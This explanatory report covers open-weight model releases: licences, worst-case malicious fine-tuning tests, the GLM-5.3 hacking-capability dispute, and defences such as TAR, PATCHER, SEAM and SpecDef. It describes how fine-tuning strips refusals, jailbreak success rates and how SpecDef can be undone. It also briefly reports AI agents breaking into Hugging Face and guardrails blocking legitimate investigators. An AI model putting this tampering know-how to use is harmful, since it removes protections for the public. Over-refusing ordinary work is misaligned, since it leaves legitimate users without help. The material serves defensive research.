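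The share of models with a use policy depends on whether Alibaba's Qwen models are counted. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving them out seems fair, since users are unlikely to follow a policy that nothing in the download mentions.

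### Why permissive licences undercut use policies

Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). These are software licences that let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, on conditions such as keeping the copyright notice.

Suppose a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a policy on its website forbidding surveillance. A firm downloads the model and builds a surveillance tool. The licence permits this, and the firm never agreed to the policy. According to Chae and colleagues, American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without giving users proper notice. The firm may also pass a modified copy to a second firm that sees the Apache licence but has never heard of the policy.

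A developer can avoid the conflict by writing the restrictions into the licence, as Meta does with Llama. In the survey, 17.8% of models had a custom licence of this kind. The developer then gives up the label "open source", because the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids licences that exclude particular fields of use. Lawyers at large customers also have to read an unfamiliar licence, which is one reason engineers like the Apache and MIT licences.

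Even a custom licence may be hard to enforce. Copyright protects human authorship, and Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to extend it to weights than to source code. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. The developer would still have to discover breaches on machines it can't see.

Nvidia's open model licence, as it stood in 2025, went further than most by addressing tampering directly. Anyone who disabled a guardrail or reduced its efficacy without replacing it with a similar one lost the right to use the model. Read literally, that could cover the tutoring company, which accidentally weakened its model's refusals. The clause gives an honest company a reason to test and repair its model, provided it knows that fine-tuning can weaken guardrails.

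### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss with ordinary weights in August 2025, after testing the effects of tampering. Its researchers assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and then train it to be more dangerous, so they did this themselves before release and measured the result.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it access to a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

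The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level in both fields. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks, defines "High" as the point at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss appeared as if it might raise biological capability slightly, but not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

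The argument holds even if someone removes the model's refusals. If the most dangerous version anyone can make still falls short of the threshold, hardening would do little to prevent a catastrophe, and the developer can spare its customers the drawbacks. This is a better basis for a release decision than confidence in refusal training, since Qi and colleagues showed that a few examples can undo that training. OpenAI also filtered some hazardous biology out of the pretraining text, a precaution that applies to every copy of the model.

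This kind of test is only as good as the attack it simulates. OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most attackers, but later attackers will have better tools, so the result is closer to a lower bound on what the model could do than an upper bound. A developer can allow for this by leaving a wide margin below the threshold. OpenAI's comparison with o3 suggests some margin, though newer models have long since surpassed o3.

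The study also covers only two kinds of catastrophe. It doesn't address fraud, harassment or advice to a suicidal teenager, where even a modestly capable model can do harm and a refusal may be the main protection. So the test can justify shipping gpt-oss without hardening it against weapon-makers, but it doesn't solve the tutoring company's problem.

### Inkling and the added-risk standard

Thinking Machines, an American AI company founded in 2025, reasoned similarly about Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open-weight models it released in the summer of 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal and outside tests and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' most harmful capabilities.

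The internal tests covered weapons and offensive hacking, ordinary misuse, and harmful content in 17 languages across text, images and audio. The multilingual tests paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes, so they could detect over-refusal as well as compliance. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

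This is broader than OpenAI's worst-case study, since it includes the everyday harms that matter to a school. But Thinking Machines based its release decision mainly on whether publishing these weights would make the world materially more dangerous than existing open-weight models already do, and concluded that it probably wouldn't. The company says that matching existing models isn't enough by itself, and that it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

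It is reasonable to measure the risk a model adds to what is already available, but new releases can raise that baseline. Suppose, hypothetically, that every developer may exceed the risk of the most dangerous open model by 5% because the increase seems immaterial. After ten such releases, the highest risk among open models has risen by 63%. One reckless release has the same effect all at once, since every later developer can use it as the baseline.

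The baseline for measuring a new model's added risk has moved quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A developer who judges a release by the risk it adds should therefore also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its "High" level.

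Thinking Machines would like to remove dangerous capabilities from a model while leaving its general intelligence intact, either by choosing the pretraining text or by intervening afterwards, but it calls this an active research question. It proposes instead to release models in stages, starting with monitored access or fine-tuning on a company's own servers, and to open the weights when the evidence supports it. This gives defenders time to prepare.

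### The dispute over GLM-5.3

When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it checked and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

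Z.ai said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is stored in the weights. The company also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, which it can do only on its own servers. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after publication.

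Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights in late August. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no safety evaluation, use policy or filter. According to *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian IT firm noze, the licence follows MIT almost word for word, with one addition. A company that sells access to the model or to fine-tuning, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion a year, must first pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review involves. This is an unusual attempt to put a condition on hosts, but it applies only to very large companies. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has a plain MIT licence and had been downloaded 441,348 times by 2 September, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

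A month later Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). The report concluded that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

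The comparison with Claude partly reflects the difference between closed and open distribution. Still, a failure rate of at least 64% under simple techniques suggests that GLM-5.3's refusals were weak to begin with, so hardening them against fine-tuning would have preserved very little.

Filtering the pretraining text might not have helped much either. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement to later training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The card says the cyber ability was emergent and grew faster than Z.ai expected, but Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Either way, the most relevant precaution was probably choosing what to train the model to do after pretraining.

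Outside tests offer qualified support for Anthropic's position on capability. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it was still behind the leading models. Completing a scenario once in several attempts is a lenient standard for reliability, but an attacker who can easily retry may not need a reliable model.

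People on both sides of the argument have commercial interests in it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills on 17 August. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that compete with Z.ai's. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution.

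In August, before Anthropic's report, Z.ai argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed providers shouldn't decide who gets them. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities.

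After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models to help investigate, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests. The staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Refusals that nobody could loosen would have hindered the investigators, who needed a model willing to discuss an attack in detail.

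## How weights are hardened against tampering

The methods for hardening weights come from research papers, and the largest model in the papers described here has about 20 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest open models. All the methods interfere with the same procedure. Fine-tuning calculates the model's loss, which is high when the model finds the example answers improbable, and then changes the weights slightly to reduce it. One step is

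θ_new = θ − η × g

Here θ stands for all the weights together. The gradient, g, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the step size.

A method called TAR searches for weights from which harmful training makes little progress. SEAM sets up the weights so that the gradients from harmful training also damage the model's general ability. SpecDef forces everyone to use a learning rate so small that training hardly changes the model.

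### TAR: rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first trains the model with an ordinary safeguard. To suppress dangerous biology, for example, this training pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise. Fine-tuning can undo this safeguard. With it alone, Llama-3-8B scored 27.3% on WMDP-Bio, close to guessing, but averaged 61.6% after attacks.

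The second phase hardens the safeguard. In an inner loop, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. In an outer loop, the developer measures how well the safeguard survived and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times. They were looking for the weights θ that minimise

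λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_ret × L_ret(θ)

The expression attack(θ) stands for the weights that a simulated attacker ends up with, and E takes the average over different attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the attack has succeeded. L_ret, the retain loss, is high when the model has lost harmless abilities. The two λs are numbers that the developer chooses to set the balance between them. The retain loss is

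L_ret(θ) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

where x is a piece of harmless text and L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting it. The second term compares the model's internal activity on that text, h_θ(x), with its activity before hardening, h₀(x), and penalises the squared distance between them.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's own loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell as usual. For dangerous knowledge, they therefore rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its guesses about the next word almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used the loss from direct preference optimisation, so that the attacked model would still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

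In August 2024, the first version of the paper claimed that TAR's safeguards survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The final version, from February 2025, reduced the claim to hundreds. Outside researchers had found that the results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a software fault had made their tests reuse orderings from the simulated attacks the model was trained on. They still found consistent resistance at 500 steps.

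In corrected tests on Llama-3-8B, the model protected with TAR scored an average of 35.2% on WMDP-Bio after 26 different attacks, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier method and 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR did much less for refusals, so it would be of little use to a developer who mainly wants refusals to last. After five attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

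The protection also lowered the biology model's accuracy on general knowledge outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%. The average drop across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions was 10.6 points. Adjusting the λs changes the balance between general accuracy and tamper resistance. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biology model's general accuracy was 62.5%, but attacks raised its WMDP-Bio score to 39.9%.

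Users could still customise the model to some extent. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose by only two points. This run used a tenth of the learning rate of one of the biology attacks, so it is evidence only for customisation at low learning rates. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that when TAR blocks an attack, the attacked model also loses general knowledge. A company that fine-tuned its model on veterinary papers could therefore damage the model's general knowledge if some of the papers covered dangerous pathogens.

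TAR protects best against attacks similar to those used in its training. One kind of attack raised an early version's WMDP-Bio score to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short form of that attack to the training, the score after the full attack fell to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that a developer can patch weaknesses one at a time, though with open weights each patch protects only later releases.

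### PATCHER: longer rehearsals

A natural response is to simulate longer attacks during training. Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance lasted longer as they lengthened the simulated attack, or inner loop, from 8 steps to 64. But each update of the original weights needed a new simulated attack, so the compute required rose quickly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June by a team mostly at Tsinghua University, describes a method called PATCHER that needs less compute.

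PATCHER simulates an attack of 300 steps and records how far it moved the weights. This displacement, δ, is the attack vector. The developer then trains the original model for up to 1,000 steps with the same δ, minimising

m × L(θ + δ) + (1 − m) × L(θ)

L is the loss on safe replies to harmful prompts, so it is low when the model refuses. Minimizing the first term trains the model to refuse even after the attack has shifted its weights, and minimizing the second trains it to refuse as released. The mixing weight m, which the team set at 0.5, balances the two terms. Then a new attack produces a new δ, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

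Reusing δ is an approximation, because the same attack would take a slightly different path once the weights had changed. The team's mathematical analysis suggests that the resulting error stays small for a limited time, and their experiments are roughly consistent with this. Keeping δ for 500 steps worked about as well as 200, while 1,000 steps gave weaker protection. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 improved protection considerably, but lengthening it further added little.

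In the main test, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. They compared PATCHER with plain refusal training, the best of the rival defences on average.

| Set of harmful prompts | Harmful replies after attack, plain refusal training | Harmful replies after attack, PATCHER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 56.0% | 18.2% | 67.5% |
| BeaverTails | 38.8% | 18.1% | 53.4% |
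| HEx-PHI | 58.6% | 26.5% | 54.8% |

These gains are large, but their size depends on which model judges the replies. The language model Qwen3-Max judged those in the table. With four other models as judges, PATCHER still came first, but its average advantage over plain refusal training shrank to between 22% and 27%. A student who labelled 650 replies by hand found about as many harmful ones as Qwen3-Max did, which is some reason to trust the larger figures, though the two often disagreed about individual replies.

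PATCHER was less effective in harder conditions. When the harmful examples came from a different dataset, the attacked model complied with 71.4% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 76.1% for plain refusal training. On Llama3-8B, the largest model in the study, PATCHER only reduced compliance from 90.7% to 56.4%. A higher learning rate also weakened the defence.

Plain refusal training took one hour, while PATCHER took 2.25 hours and about a quarter more memory. A version of PATCHER that runs attack and defence in parallel took 1.55 hours but needed about 2.6 times the memory of plain training. The extra computing is a minor expense for a company that has already paid for pretraining. The hardened model also stayed useful, scoring higher on general knowledge than the model with plain refusal training after both were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions or code with some harmful examples mixed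 in.

All these results come from the team that developed PATCHER. The code is public, so others can check the results. Those checks would need to include much larger models and attackers who choose their settings with PATCHER in mind.

### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

TAR can ruin an attacked model as a side effect. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, make this the aim. Their method, SEAM, compares two gradients. One, g_a, is the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful answers would push the weights, and the other, g_b, is the corresponding direction for ordinary helpful answers. The self-destructive loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

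L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results, and the double bars mean a gradient's length. The loss is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so training the model to minimise it turns them toward opposite directions. A step that makes harmful answers more probable then makes helpful answers less probable, so an attacker who trains the model for misuse also damages it.

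A short attack might end before doing much damage. SEAM therefore adds two more terms:

L = L_ul + a × L_up + b × L_sd

The unlearning loss, L_ul, pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training to restore them and damages the model more in the process. The utility loss, L_up, trains the model to give refusals that GPT-4o wrote, which also keeps its general abilities stable. The numbers a and b set the balance between the losses. When Wang and colleagues left out L_up, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing before any attack. Without L_sd, attacks no longer damaged the model.

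Minimising the self-destructive term, L_sd, exactly would require the Hessian, a table of how each part of the gradient changes with each weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have 49 quintillion entries. SEAM instead moves the weights a tiny distance and measures how the gradients change. Even with this shortcut, adding L_sd roughly tripled the training time.

SEAM degraded Llama-2-7b much less than TAR degraded Llama-3-8B, although the tests differed. Llama-2-7b's average score on four general benchmarks fell from 51.6% to 50.8%. After harmless fine-tuning, the SEAM version did slightly better than the original model on two tasks and slightly worse on two others. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, 16% instead of 24%.

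The model stayed mostly harmless under weak attacks. The strongest attacks lowered its general score to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score, a rating from an automatic classifier, exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main experiment met that standard.

Another of their results doesn't fit well with this. They trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from seven others. The weakest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and left the general score at 49.7%, so the attack narrowly succeeded by their own standard. The undefended model's harmfulness score was 27.1%, so SEAM still helped, but it may protect less well against kinds of harm that the developer didn't anticipate.

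SEAM may protect better against careless fine-tuning than against deliberate attacks. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%. The SEAM-protected model's score reached only 9.5%, and the model kept its general abilities. A business that uploaded unfiltered customer conversations could therefore still get a working model.

A criminal who destroys a model while tampering with it loses only a copy, and can download the weights again and try a gentler attack. The deterrent is therefore the resources wasted on each failed attempt. Wang and colleagues leave for future research the attacks that matter most here, which pursue a harmful task while trying to preserve the model's abilities. They also haven't tested SEAM on very large models.

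### SpecDef: making all training slow

TAR, PATCHER and SEAM all need examples of the harm they are meant to prevent. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes spectral deformation, or SpecDef, which needs no such examples. It rewrites some of the model's layers so that the model's outputs stay the same but further training becomes nearly impossible.

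The method relies on the smoothness constant, L, which measures how sharply the gradient can change as the weights move. When the gradient changes sharply, a large step can overshoot the minimum and increase the loss. For basic gradient descent, a stable learning rate is about 1/L, so if L rises a hundredfold from 10 to 1,000, the learning rate has to fall from about 0.1 to about 0.001.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the loss ½(L × u² + v²), which is lowest when both are zero. With L at 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks v by 10%, so v halves in about 7 steps. Raising L to 1,000 makes the loss much steeper in u, and keeping the learning rate at 0.1 would multiply u by −99 at every step, so training would diverge. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 prevents this, but each step then shrinks v by only 0.1%, and halving it takes about 693 steps.

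SpecDef creates this steepness by altering weight matrices. Any weight matrix W can be written as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V describe directions and Σ lists the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each direction. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a big number, α, to give a new list, Σ′, and a new matrix, W′ = U Σ′ Vᵀ. It then inserts an extra layer,

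C = U Σ (Σ′)⁻¹ Uᵀ

which shrinks the result by the same amount, so that C × W′ = W. The superscript T flips a matrix across its diagonal, and (Σ′)⁻¹ reverses the stretching in Σ′.

With single numbers in place of matrices, a layer that multiplies by 2 might become one that multiplies by 2,000, followed by one that multiplies by 0.001. The output is still twice the input. But adding 0.001 to the second layer's multiplier now doubles the output, whereas adding 0.001 to the original 2 would have changed it by 0.05%. Rosati and colleagues prove that L has a lower bound that grows with a matrix's largest singular value, so a developer can raise L by raising α.

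For the fastest methods that use only gradients, the number of steps grows with the square root of L, so an attacker needs only ten times as many steps when L increases a hundredfold. SpecDef is meant to hinder attackers much more than this. Many language models stop learning when the learning rate falls below about one in a million, because the updates become too small to have an effect. If α is large enough, every learning rate is either too small to teach the model anything or large enough to wreck it.

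Altering ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. With α as high as a billion, Llama-3.1-8B's scores on standard tests changed by no more than about a point. The extra layers make the model larger and therefore more expensive for everyone who runs it. When Rosati and colleagues altered every layer of a small model with 360 million weights, it grew to 876 million, though their main experiments altered only five layers.

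Setting α too low can leave a model easier to attack than having no defence. With α at 1,000, an attack on gpt-oss-20b reached its target in about 16 steps instead of 580, though it badly damaged the model in at least one run. Rosati and colleagues explain that the steeper slope speeds up training as long as the steps remain stable. With α at 10,000, every run ruined the model. A developer would therefore have to test each model to find a safe value.

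### Comparing the methods

Rosati and colleagues also compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences. They fine-tuned each defended model on biology and counted the steps until its WMDP-Bio score passed 60%, repeating the test at up to five learning rates. Most of the ten, including ELM and RMU, are unlearning methods, which train a finished model to suppress what it has learned. RepNoise turns the model's internal activity on harmful text into noise. The table gives a selection.

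| Defence | Score before attack | Steps to 60%, lowest learning rate | Steps to 60%, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached in 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached in 510 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 66 |
| Pretraining data filtering | 40.8% | No result given | 126 |
| SpecDef added to ELM | 20.4% | Model collapsed | Model collapsed |

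An attacker can choose the learning rate, so the last column matters most. At the highest rate, the nine defences that alter a finished model all failed within about 66 steps. TAR held out longest of these, and at the lowest rate it held up well, scoring only 30.7% after 510 steps. But a defence that works only at low learning rates is of little use. A claim of resistance to hundreds of steps can therefore be true in one set of tests and false in another.

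The filtered model resisted longest of the defences the attack overcame, but it is a different model from Llama, so the comparison is rough. The scores also can't be compared with those in Tamirisa and colleagues' paper, because the undefended Llama model started at 70.5% there.

SpecDef's result depends on counting a model's collapse as a success for the defence. Rosati and colleagues define collapse as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The attacker failed to get a useful biology model, but an accountant who wanted a useful tax model would have failed too.

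SpecDef also withstood three training methods designed to cope with steep slopes, once α was large enough. It worked on the image generator Stable Diffusion too. After fine-tuning intended to restore the ability to generate nude images, a detector counted 311 instances of nudity in images from an unprotected model, about 128 from one with an earlier defence, and none from the one with SpecDef.

### Accidents and determined adversaries

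Rosati and colleagues use "safety" to mean preventing accidental tampering and "security" to mean stopping deliberate attackers. They recommend SpecDef for safety and prove that it can't guarantee security.

SpecDef is awkward even for the first purpose because it slows training on any data, whether about nerve agents, school lessons or legal contracts. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation. The tutoring company wouldn't lose its model's refusals by accident, but only because it couldn't fine-tune the model at all. LoRA adapters wouldn't help, since gpt-oss-20b's collapses occurred during LoRA fine-tuning.

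If customers can't customise a model, they lose much of the reason for choosing open weights. They could still run it on their own machines, inspect it and prompt it, and some users want nothing more. SpecDef might suit a filter model that customers aren't meant to modify. But a firm that wants to teach a general-purpose model a specialist task would get little from a hardened one and could download another. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will slow training only on chosen kinds of data, but they haven't built one.

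Rosati and colleagues' security theorem covers methods that leave a model's outputs essentially unchanged and slow its training by making the loss steeper. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network other than its weight matrices don't amplify signals much. Under further technical assumptions, it extends to common designs such as the transformer, the basis of nearly all language models. Within this class, methods can raise the steepness without limit only through the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo the increase, using an amount of computation that grows linearly with the size of the model.

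More exactly, if M is the largest singular value in the defended model, the attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by working with a model about k times as large. Suppose the defender has raised M to a million. A model twice as large brings it down to 1,000, and one six times as large brings it down to 10. If the defender raises M to a billion instead, the attacker needs a model nine times as large to reach 10. Making the defence a thousand times stronger has raised the attacker's cost by only half.

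Rosati and colleagues confirmed this pattern on the model with 360 million weights. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning removed its refusals. With α at 100,000 in every layer, an attacker needed a model about four times the size of the defended one. With α at 10 million, the attacker needed a model about ten times the size, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The same multiple would be a much greater obstacle for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers only had enough computing power to test the attack against one altered layer.

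They conclude more broadly that any defence that works by prolonging harmful training has the same weakness. This goes somewhat beyond the theorem. To rule out other ways of slowing an attacker, such as starting the model far from any harmful solution, they rely on earlier research and on the poor record of methods that tried. The formal result also doesn't strictly cover TAR, PATCHER and SEAM, because all three change the model's outputs to some degree. Restoring normal training speed doesn't supply knowledge that a model never had, so an attacker facing a model trained on filtered data would still have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

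For methods that the theorem does cover, the remaining protection is the money an attacker must spend to remove the safeguard. Rosati and colleagues expect this to deter people with little skill or money, but not a state that wants a weapon. For lasting security, they suggest looking at other techniques, such as hardware attestation, in which a chip proves that it is running approved software. Attestation would limit where people could run the model, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights. Also, only one attacker has to spend the money, because they can then upload the modified model for everyone else to download for free.

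## What independent tests show about hardened weights

Much of the evidence for hardening comes from the researchers who designed the methods. Hardened models held up much less well when outsiders made more attempts and used more varied attacks. TamperBench is the broadest of these outside tests.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most about 8 billion weights. Sixteen were ordinary releases, and the other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other research teams had hardened and published. One of those five was protected with TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training.

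Two of the nine kinds of tampering imitate accidents by fine-tuning either the whole model or a LoRA adapter on harmless text from books. Six use harmful examples. The last manipulates the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

Fine-tuning results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, so a single run can make a weak safeguard look strong. The researchers therefore made 40 attempts for each model and each kind of fine-tuning, using software that chose the next settings based on earlier results. They discarded every attempt that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%. They reported the remaining attempt with the highest StrongREJECT score, which measures harmfulness from 0 to 1.

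Without this 10% rule, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

All 21 models reached a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Training on harmless data raised scores less, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct still averaged 0.35 afterward.

Smaller models often scored lower, but not necessarily because they resisted tampering. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-weight version 0.84, yet they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The small model scored lower because its harmful answers were lower in quality. Larger models were no safer. In a preliminary test with somewhat different data, harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

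Four of the five hardened models gained little or no protection against malicious tampering. One of the four used CRL, which trains a model to group its internal representations of harmful prompts together so that it can't answer them in detail. Its worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary Llama model.

TAR did better, lowering worst-case harmfulness by 0.12. After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of the time on average, while the ordinary model refused 10%. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that drop to answer format, because the model often wrote out an answer without giving the letter the test asked for. When they had a language model regrade the replies, the score rose by 6 points, to 24%, so format accounts for less than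 half of the drop by either estimate.

TAR's low starting point also affects how to read its harmfulness score. The 10% rule compares each tampered model with its own score before tampering, so a tampered TAR model needed to score only about 16% on MMLU-Pro to meet it, where guessing earns roughly 10%. An attacker who got past its refusals would have a poor assistant, which gives some protection, but honest users would have the same poor assistant.

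### Seven defences rebuilt

The published models might have been poor implementations of good methods, so Hossain and colleagues reimplemented seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings the original papers recommended.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
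| TAR | Average harmfulness down from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro down from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09 on the Llama models, with average harmfulness still at least 0.70 |

The last row needs some caution. CTRL rewrites training examples in a way that is meant to make a model safer, but ordinary training on the same data without the rewriting did similar damage, so the data or settings may be at fault rather than the method. The T-Vaccine paper measured ability only after users had fine-tuned the model for a task, so the method may not be intended to do well before that.

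A defence could also fail because the researchers had reproduced it incorrectly, so they checked some of their versions against easier attacks. One was Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves as little as possible. Their version cut harmfulness from 0.18 to 0.03 against one LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B, so it evidently has some effect, but not enough to withstand a search for the best attack.

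### Weaker attacks and accidents

Several of these defences were designed to resist weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a milder test, with at most 64 training steps and data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. They tuned two defences for this test, Booster and another team's version of TAR. For each model, they found the most damaging mild attack, searched for the defence settings that best withstood it, and then searched again for attacks on the model with those settings.

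Tuning helped, though unevenly. Tuned Booster cut harmfulness after the mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. Tuned TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also reduced general ability less than the default one did. Every version still scored 0.82 or higher for harmfulness after the full-strength LoRA attack.

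A developer who adopts Booster can't assume that a good result on one model will carry over to the next. The results also suggest that Booster might benefit a business that uploads customer conversations with a few bad ones among them, since this is roughly the situation in the mild test. Such a business makes one or two runs, chooses settings that suit its own task and stops when the chatbot works, whereas an attacker can make dozens of runs and keep the most harmful result.

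Suppose hardening lowers the chance that any single run breaks the safeguard from 50% to 10%, and that runs are independent. The business, with one run, now keeps its safeguard nine times out of ten instead of five. An attacker who makes 40 runs still succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5%

The same defence is worth a good deal to the business and almost nothing against the attacker.

The direct evidence on accidents is weaker than this argument suggests. After harmless fine-tuning, the published CRL model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for ordinary Llama. That improvement is too small for a school to stop testing its chatbot.

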